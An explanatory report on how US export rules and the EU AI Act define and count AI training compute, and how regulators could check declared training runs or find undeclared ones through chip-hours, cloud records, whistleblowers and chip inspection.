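The owner has the same 120,000 chips in every row. At 8 bits, each hall exceeds the threshold by itself, so the owner reports in all four cases. Both versions also required whoever had the cluster to report it. A developer that rented 30,000 chips from each of four cloud companies would not have had a cluster to report, though its training run might still have been large enough to report.

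A slow link between halls used to be an obstacle to training one model across them. If the model has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, one exchange over a single link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. Doing that after every training step would leave the chips idle most of the time. But Harned points to methods such as Google's DiPaCo, in which groups of chips work separately for long periods between exchanges. With ten-second steps and an exchange every 500 steps, exchanges over the same link would add only about 3% to the training time. These methods can reduce the model's quality, so fast links are still an advantage.

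The single-site condition now fits large clusters poorly, even when their operators are not trying to avoid it. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that power and cooling limits are now pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centres. Harned notes that California's proposed SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, used the same speed and network figures as the executive order but did not require a cluster to be at one site.

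US export law still has an even tighter physical boundary in its definition of a supercomputer. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the definition covers systems with at least 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An operator could exceed that volume just by leaving more space between the racks.

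### Chips for rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau already knew in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres in other countries. It now regards the practice as circumvention, and announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

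Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for a single model. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is exempt. The customer's description of its work is therefore important, because the same chips can do both exempt and non-exempt work.

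The Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to use totals like this much more widely. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have given many countries a TPP allowance. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, had a separate exception, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Bureau explained in guidance that once a company gained its own authorisation, its new chips would no longer count against the host country's allowance. A country could then have hosted far more computing power than its official total included.

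The 2026 rule fixes the site boundary differently from the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster explains that the 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or spread over "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Whether sites are linked depends on how the operator runs them, so distance or a slightly slower cable is not enough to separate them. This is also harder to check than link speed. An operator could run ten sites separately and provide 750 H100s to Chinese customers at each, staying below the limit at every site while supplying 7,500 in total. If a customer then used a method like DiPaCo to train one model across all ten, officials would have to decide whether the customer's software had linked data centres that the operator kept separate. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises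 companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

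## What the EU counts as training compute

The EU regulates AI models partly by how much compute was used to train them, so its rules depend on which compute counts. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative compute (all the training compute that counts towards the legal total) exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act treats a model that has them as a systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

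The Act says little about what "cumulative" includes. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph, includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are much more detailed. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

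The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The draft had proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples were academic projects that the law wasn't meant to cover.

### Contesting the presumption

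A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. They report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it.

The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It must support this with evidence, such as benchmark scores (or forecast scores if training isn't finished) and details of the model's size and data. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the obligations end then, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the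 facts change substantially.

When deciding whether to exempt a model, the Commission compares it with the most advanced models at the time and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore become easier to exempt as larger models appear, even if the threshold stays the same.

A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still fall under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission may designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria that go beyond compute. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Staying under the threshold still shifts the burden of proof to the Commission, which has to notice a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make the case for designating it. At 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has to show that its model is less capable than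 the leading ones.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Compute used to directly update the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, always counts. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, unlike in the American TPP formula.

Pre-training and fine-tuning both count. Although the recital refers to activities before deployment, the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life and expects the provider to keep tracking its total compute after release. A developer therefore can't release a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and do the rest of the training afterwards without notifying anyone.

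**Reinforcement learning** has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The Commission's annex on training compute doesn't mention it by name, but the adjustments clearly count, and under the general rule so should the computation used for the attempts. The attempts can account for nearly all of the computation. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. Providers may leave out the training of a separate "reward model" that scores the attempts.

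**Synthetic data** is training material that an AI model has generated. If the data isn't public, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including any output it discarded, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. If the data is public, the provider needn't count this computation, because public synthetic data can be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A provider slightly over the threshold could lower its total by publishing a synthetic dataset, but this would also give the data to its competitors.

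**Distillation** doesn't oblige a provider to count the compute that trained the large model.

For **merged models**, the Commission counts the training compute of everything that went into them. It would therefore count 10²⁶ FLOP for the ten joined models described earlier, while Erben and colleagues would count 10²⁵.

Compute used for **failed runs and experiments** doesn't count if researchers only learned lessons from them. But if a developer starts training its final model from an experiment's parameters, that experiment's compute counts. Otherwise, a developer could exclude the first half of its training by calling it "research".

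Providers may also leave out the compute used for evaluations and for recalculating intermediate results that chips discarded to save memory. The forward pass, which runs data through the model, is about a third of the arithmetic in training, so a developer that repeats all of it does about a third more work than it has to report.

### The 30% error margin

Providers may use any estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ is therefore consistent with a true total above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

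The provider must use its best judgement, so it may not deliberately pick the lowest figure in the range, but it would be hard to prove that the choice was deliberate. The Commission could address this with an upper bound like the Green500's, by requiring a provider to notify it whenever the top of the range exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The Joint Research Centre study's definition

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend defining training compute to include all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. In doubtful cases, regulators would count computation if it either updates those parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

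They chose a general principle because a list of techniques would quickly go out of date. They say they would not have predicted a year earlier that DeepSeek would spend roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Exclusions are also hard to apply, because chip records don't show which technique each operation belonged to. They oppose even an exemption for safety training, since the same techniques can make a model more capable.

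This definition is narrower than the Commission's, despite its name. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can store the data and train other models on it, much like text written by people. They acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation as part of the total, which probably left the Commission little choice but to count it.

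| Computation | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| A model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Training a reward model | Leave out | Usually leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples | Leave out if reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out if reusable |
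| Training the large model in distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging variants of one base model | Count all training of the combined parameters | Count the base once and add the rest |
| Failed runs and experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

The study would also excuse providers from tracking minor operations in detail if together they take less than 20% of the total. It argues that thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten, so an error of this size rarely matters. It would matter near the threshold, where a run of 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be reported as 0.99 × 10²⁵. Under the proposal, the regulator could demand the missing figures, but it would first have to suspect an undercount.

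### If only one training run counted

Pistillo and Villalobos examined what developers could do under a definition that covered only the initial run. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines. President Biden's executive order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then train it further on general data with another 5 × 10²⁵. Neither stage would exceed the threshold, although together they would use 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

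They didn't want to count all fine-tuning, because most of it was tiny and more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models were already online. They proposed counting it only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Counting the aggregate stops developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large job into small ones.

The 15% comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so an improvement has to be about 2% before researchers can be confident it is real. By the formula, that takes 14.4% more compute:

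0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The proposal leaves a gap of its own, because a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could receive 14% more compute, reach 1.03 × 10²⁶ and still avoid the American threshold. The EU's approach is simpler and has no such gap because it counts everything the developer does.

They also looked at model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parts to a trained model and continues training. They estimated that this uses 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch, and proposed an EU threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. The Commission's rule on reused parameters now counts both stages of training toward the total. Any remaining saving looks like an ordinary efficiency gain, and a special threshold for each efficient technique would be hard to maintain.

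### Can developers trace synthetic data?

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the Commission's consultation, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to count compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset, and that isolating the compute used to generate the parts they keep is technically infeasible.

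The Commission's rule largely avoids this problem because discarded samples count too. A developer doesn't need to trace which samples it kept, only to know how much text it generated and with which model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion parameters to generate a trillion tokens:

- If it keeps everything, generation takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold, and even a poor estimate would hardly affect the total.
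- If it needs a trillion tokens but keeps only one in ten, it has to generate ten trillion, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20% of the threshold.

The larger job would take about 1.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost around $2.8 million at $2 an hour. A company would have a record of spending that much, so the objection is weakest for large jobs, where the amount matters most.

The compute behind synthetic data is harder to count when the data comes from outside the company. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. A developer that buys private data like this can't calculate how much compute went into it. The guidelines also don't explain how to count the compute for a dataset that five models share. If the developer includes all of it in each model's total, it reports the same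 compute five times. If the developer divides the compute among the models, it can choose whichever division suits it. Finally, a developer may leave out a failed experiment but not the rejected samples from a successful one, and the developer decides which experiments count as failures.

### A distilled model counted three ways

Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the teacher took 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. The developer then trains a "student" model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. For each of those tokens, the teacher also calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the student learns to imitate those probabilities.

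| What the total includes | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The teacher's calculations for the student as well | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The teacher's training as well | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The middle row is probably correct under the guidelines, provided the teacher's output isn't public. Training on 3% more text would take the student over the threshold. If the teacher instead generated 500 billion of the student's ten trillion training tokens, its share of the compute would fall to 4 × 10²³ FLOP and the total to 2.2 × 10²⁴. The developer can therefore change the total more than fourfold by choosing how to distil, although the two methods may not produce equally good students.

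Including the teacher's training compute would instead count too much. A student with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, would exceed the threshold just because it had the same teacher. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to determine how much a teacher's compute contributes to the student's ability.

Pistillo and Villalobos would either regulate any student whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the EU threshold for reused models to 10²⁴ FLOP, to account for the tenfold compute saving they estimate. Either rule would cover the student here. The tenfold figure is shaky for distillation because it rests partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and smaller students may also perform worse. In the direct comparison they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving that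 would justify a threshold of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

They also worry that a developer could train a large teacher model, never sell it and release only the student. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product. A teacher arguably fits that description, but the guidelines don't mention this case.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, disagrees with the simple reading of the annex and concludes that a distilled model's total includes the compute of the original. The guidelines partly support this, because they treat everything a provider develops from its main training run as the same model, and mention distillation in that context. Yet the annex excludes the teacher's training even when teacher and student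 are the same model. The Commission needs to clarify this, since the student in the example could be a systemic risk on one reading and not on the other.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

When a company modifies another company's model, the European Commission considers it the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original posed a systemic risk, the new model is presumed to pose one too.

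A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original was a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it was an ordinary general-purpose model. For an ordinary model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this substitute limit is 80 times lower than the true one, so the company has a good reason to find out how much compute the original used.

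Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, increasing a model's training compute by a third would reduce its error by about 4%, twice the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect. But smaller modifications can also matter. Erben and colleagues describe one stage in training Tülu 405B, an open model based on Llama, that used about 0.001% of the original compute and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The Commission accepts that few modifications today use a third of the original compute, and describes the rule as forward-looking.

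The rule also allows two independent companies to train a model past 10²⁵ FLOP between them without either having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the modification is only 31% of the original, so the second company isn't a provider, and the first isn't responsible for what the second did. If the first company had done the extra training itself, or paid the second to do it, all of that compute would have counted toward the first company's total.

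The draft guidelines would have added the two amounts. The *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* response objected that a small company could then become responsible for a systemic-risk model after a trivial change, and might avoid safety improvements for that reason. The criticism was fair, and the section on modifications in the final guidelines has no such rule. A compromise would be to add the amounts only when the modification exceeds 15% of the original, which would cover the example and still spare companies that make small changes.

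### Whether to raise the threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, without a new law. Erben and colleagues advise raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the regulator can properly examine only a limited number and because the current figure includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. This assumes that the most capable models also used the most training compute, which is no longer certain.

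Raising the threshold once wouldn't work for long. The study estimates that training compute for leading models grows four to five times a year, so a threshold ten times higher would be in the same position relative to those models after about a year and a half. This is the reason for regular reviews, although developers could time their training runs around the review dates. A later chapter tentatively favours continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

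The threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. But one company's announcement could then move it substantially. If the largest known run was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer claimed one of 10²⁷, the threshold would double, and every model trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below it.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would include. They projected global AI compute, assumed 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that portion among large and small models following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

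| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run | – | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The relative threshold gives the regulator a steady workload, while the fixed ones take in more new models each year. These counts aren't forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. They include some models that will never be on sale there and some that may not be general-purpose, but they leave out modified versions, and the database behind the forecast includes only notable models. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007, so a single number is a poor basis for planning a regulator's staffing.

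France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption, though the Act already has one. The industry response quoted above also asked for 10²⁶. The software trade group BSA (2025) objected to relying on a rigid compute threshold at all, saying it could misidentify which companies the law covers.

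The Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to one in April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months. It seems not to have acted since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, and mentions no change to the threshold. It also covers an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check the compute figures that providers report, because the Act's most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations.

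## Checking a declared training run and finding an undeclared one

Regulators currently rely on companies to report how much compute they used to train a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules in the EU, the US and the UK included no independent technical way to confirm the figure. But a regulator can test a declared figure without new technology, because the two standard ways to estimate training compute use different facts about the run. Finding an undeclared run is harder and requires evidence from cloud companies, electricity meters, employees or the chips.

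### Two estimates of one run

The hardware estimate, used earlier for the 10,000-chip cluster, multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilisation. The parameter estimate, used earlier for the distilled model, starts from the model instead:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Erben and colleagues tried this shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6% less than a detailed calculation.

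The hardware estimate is only as accurate as its utilisation figure. It covers only chips whose records the inspector can see, which excludes any that generated purchased training data. Chip records also don't separate the operations that the law counts from the rest, and when two jobs share a chip, current software can't measure the utilisation of each.

The parameter estimate assumes that the model uses every parameter once for each token. Some image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the estimate is too low for them. It is also too low for texts of 100,000 tokens or more, because comparing tokens with one another takes a lot of extra computation. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its parts, so the estimate is far too high if someone enters all the parameters instead of the active ones.

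Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation because it works for any training method and reveals less about the model, but they want providers to report both. For 23 models with enough published detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

DeepSeek (2024) published nearly everything an inspector would need to check its V3 model. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours.

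| Parameters entered | Calculation | FLOP | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Total | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

An inspector could work out which row is wrong without knowing about mixture-of-experts models. The chips ran for a combined total of about 10 billion seconds, and an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. The next table gives the most computation the chips could have done in that time if they never waited for data.

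| Peak speed | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Most the chips could have done, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

The chips would have had to run at three times their dense 8-bit peak for the whole period to perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The smaller figure requires only 33% of their 16-bit peak, an ordinary rate. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, so the first row doesn't quite prove that V3 was below the EU's threshold. But DeepSeek would have had to keep its chips at half of their 8-bit peak throughout training to cross that threshold.

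A later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token. That is a little more than six times 37 billion, probably because it includes the work of comparing tokens. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also reports a speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. Multiplying that speed by the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage gives the same total.

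This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. Multiplying by 250 billion operations and dividing by the chips and the seconds in a day gives exactly 385 trillion, so the engineers seem to have calculated the speed from the model's design. A hardware estimate that uses such a speed is the parameter estimate in another form, and the two are bound to agree. (By another convention, which counts comparisons between tokens that the model can skip, the speed was 432 trillion and the utilisation 44%.)

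The training time provides the real check. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported five months earlier. To make the two estimates independent, an inspector needs to measure utilisation from the counters on the chips. On one of their own jobs, Nvidia's researchers found that the counters showed half the utilisation that the training software reported.

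### Why a low figure is harder to disprove

Chip-hours put an upper limit on total compute but almost no lower limit. They are therefore good for detecting overstated compute, but a developer facing regulation would rather understate it.

The developer with the 4,000-chip cluster described earlier could perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation but declare 0.92 × 10²⁵, which would look to an inspector like a slightly inefficient run at 30%. From the chip-hours and the usual utilisation range of 20% to 60%, the inspector can conclude only that the true total was probably between 0.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁵. The parameter estimate narrows this range only if the inspector can confirm the number of training tokens from the developer's data records, because nobody can determine that number from the finished model.

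Erben and colleagues call this comparison a concordance check. They would treat estimates more than ten times apart as evidence of non-compliance. The wrong count for DeepSeek-V3 would fail, since it is 16 times the hardware estimate. But they note that honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, so a regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation when the gap is much smaller than tenfold.

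They also suggest that a provider report the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which seems a mistake because the harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number. For estimates of 0.6 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵, it is 0.92 × 10²⁵, just below the EU's threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.3 × 10²⁵. A regulator worried about understatement should use the higher estimate unless the provider can explain the gap.

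Energy use provides a third estimate, and the AI Act already requires providers to document it. An H800 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have used at most about 2 gigawatt-hours. Much higher electricity use would suggest unreported chip-hours, although cooling and other equipment also add to the total.

An inspector can respond more directly to suspiciously poor utilisation by working out how fast the declared job should have run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if chips were also doing undeclared work, the declared work would look unnecessarily slow, or the chips would draw more power than the declared work needed. In the example, an inspector would ask why a team that usually reaches 40% utilisation managed only 30% this time. The paper lists the modelling behind such a judgement as an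 open research problem, but a regulator could start by comparing a developer's runs with one another.

These comparisons need the number and type of chips, the measured utilisation, the training time, the model's design and the amount of data. The last two are often trade secrets, but the Commission can already demand them. A summary for each stage of training would usually be enough. Erben and colleagues advise against asking for every chip's log, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. Researchers have compared the two estimates for years using public information, but nobody seems to have tested the method on a developer who meant to mislead.

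### Models that perform too well

A regulator can also test the model itself. A language model's error falls fairly smoothly as its training compute rises, so a good benchmark score suggests a minimum amount of compute. Erben and colleagues propose spot checks of this kind on models whose developers say they are well below the threshold. If the model is on sale, the test doesn't require the developer to reveal any secrets, but the inspector must be able to test the same version that customers use.

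DeepSeek-V3 would have failed this test. According to DeepSeek, it outperformed the other open models of its time, yet it took about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, five months of progress would explain only a factor of about 1.5. But the chip-hours and the model's design both support DeepSeek's low figure. So a surprisingly good score is a reason to ask for records, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. The test will probably flag honest developers more often as distillation and longer reasoning become more common, since both improve a model's scores without adding much to its own training compute.

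### Asking the cloud company

Many developers rent their chips, and the cloud company has its own record of how many they used and for how long. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time gives an upper bound on the computing they did, without relying on the developer's word. The type of hardware is also evidence, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for three months is probably training a large model.

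Ansari rates these billing records as usable now. Cloud companies already collect them to charge customers and catch fraud, and they don't contain the developer's code or data. Software can also guess what a job is from its power use and network traffic. In cooperative conditions, such programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That is accurate enough to justify an inquiry but not to settle it, because one job in 20 gets the wrong label.

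Erben and colleagues see two main obstacles. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments, above all the US. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud supplier, so the second record is hardly independent. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figures. This avoids the jurisdiction problem, but it would mostly help with developers who already report honestly.

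### Looking for runs that nobody declared

All these checks start from a declared figure or a known model. To find a training run that the developer didn't declare, a regulator first has to know who has enough chips to do one.

| Source of evidence | What an inspector needs | What it exposes | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer identification | Names, owners and chip-hours from all large cloud companies | Who rents how much, but not code or data | Banks do it to prevent money laundering; Executive Order 14110 applied the idea to foreign cloud customers |
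| Register of large clusters | Reports from owners and chip sellers | Location and size of data centres | The same order required it before its revocation |
| Power and satellite evidence | Meter readings or images, then a visit | The scale of a site, but not its work | Utilities already meter large sites; error rates for spotting AI training are unknown |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who know what the company declared, and a safe way to report | Whatever the rules let employees discuss | Common in other fields, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act |

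Customer identification would work best with a running total. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a first warning might come at 3.5 million. To catch runs split between cloud companies, someone would also have to combine the companies' totals for each customer's real owner.

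Ansari considers the American order proof that governments can run this kind of reporting. That seems too strong, given the unfinished reporting rule described earlier. The order showed that a government could write a reporting requirement, but not that the resulting reports would be complete.

**Cluster registers** cover companies that own their chips. Much of the information is public, because companies often announce their largest purchases. Meta said in 2024 that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Regulators could fill the gaps by requiring chip sellers to report large orders. A register could also list individual chips, which Ansari thinks would soon be feasible because so few factories make advanced chips. A server at a known location could check that a chip is where its owner says by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply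 proves the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A register of chip owners shows who could have trained a large model. The inspector still has to ask each owner what the chips were doing, which is manageable while only a few companies have clusters large enough to train such a model.

Large sites are easier to detect by their power use than small ones. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would hardly be noticeable in an industrial district. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and infrared satellite images can show the heat from a site of that size. But a data centre used for weather forecasting looks much the same from outside, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly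 suggest AI training. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement that can help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

**Whistleblowing** requires no new technology, and large models have many witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, with discussion limited to an agreed list of subjects to protect trade secrets. Showing employees the declarations is particularly useful for compute thresholds, because an engineer who knows that a run used 8 million chip-hours can't tell that a filing is false without knowing what it said.

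How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect the number of witnesses to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

In 2023 the most detailed plan for checking training runs relied on the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that governments could use even on each other. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It has several steps:

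1. At random times, built-in software on each AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and calculates a hash. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would change if the data did.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
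4. The developer shows which transcript produced each hash. Both sides then test the transcript on computers they trust, without handing the model or data to the inspectors.
5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which ones exist.

Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every chip, because they need to find only one that took part in an undeclared run. Shavit imagined a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would need at least 1,273 of them, and each of those would have a 95% chance of having saved a hash. A randomly chosen chip would therefore expose the run with a probability of 1,273 ÷ 10 million × 0.95, or about 0.012%. For a 90% chance of catching it within a month, inspectors would have to check:

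ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00012) ≈ 19,000 chips

That is about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job takes 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers have held up fairly well. The number of inspections needed depends on the total speed of the world's chips, and Epoch AI's estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents is about half of what Shavit assumed. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass Shavit's figure within about a year, and detecting runs of 10²⁵ FLOP will take more and more inspections. Detecting runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only a tenth as many.

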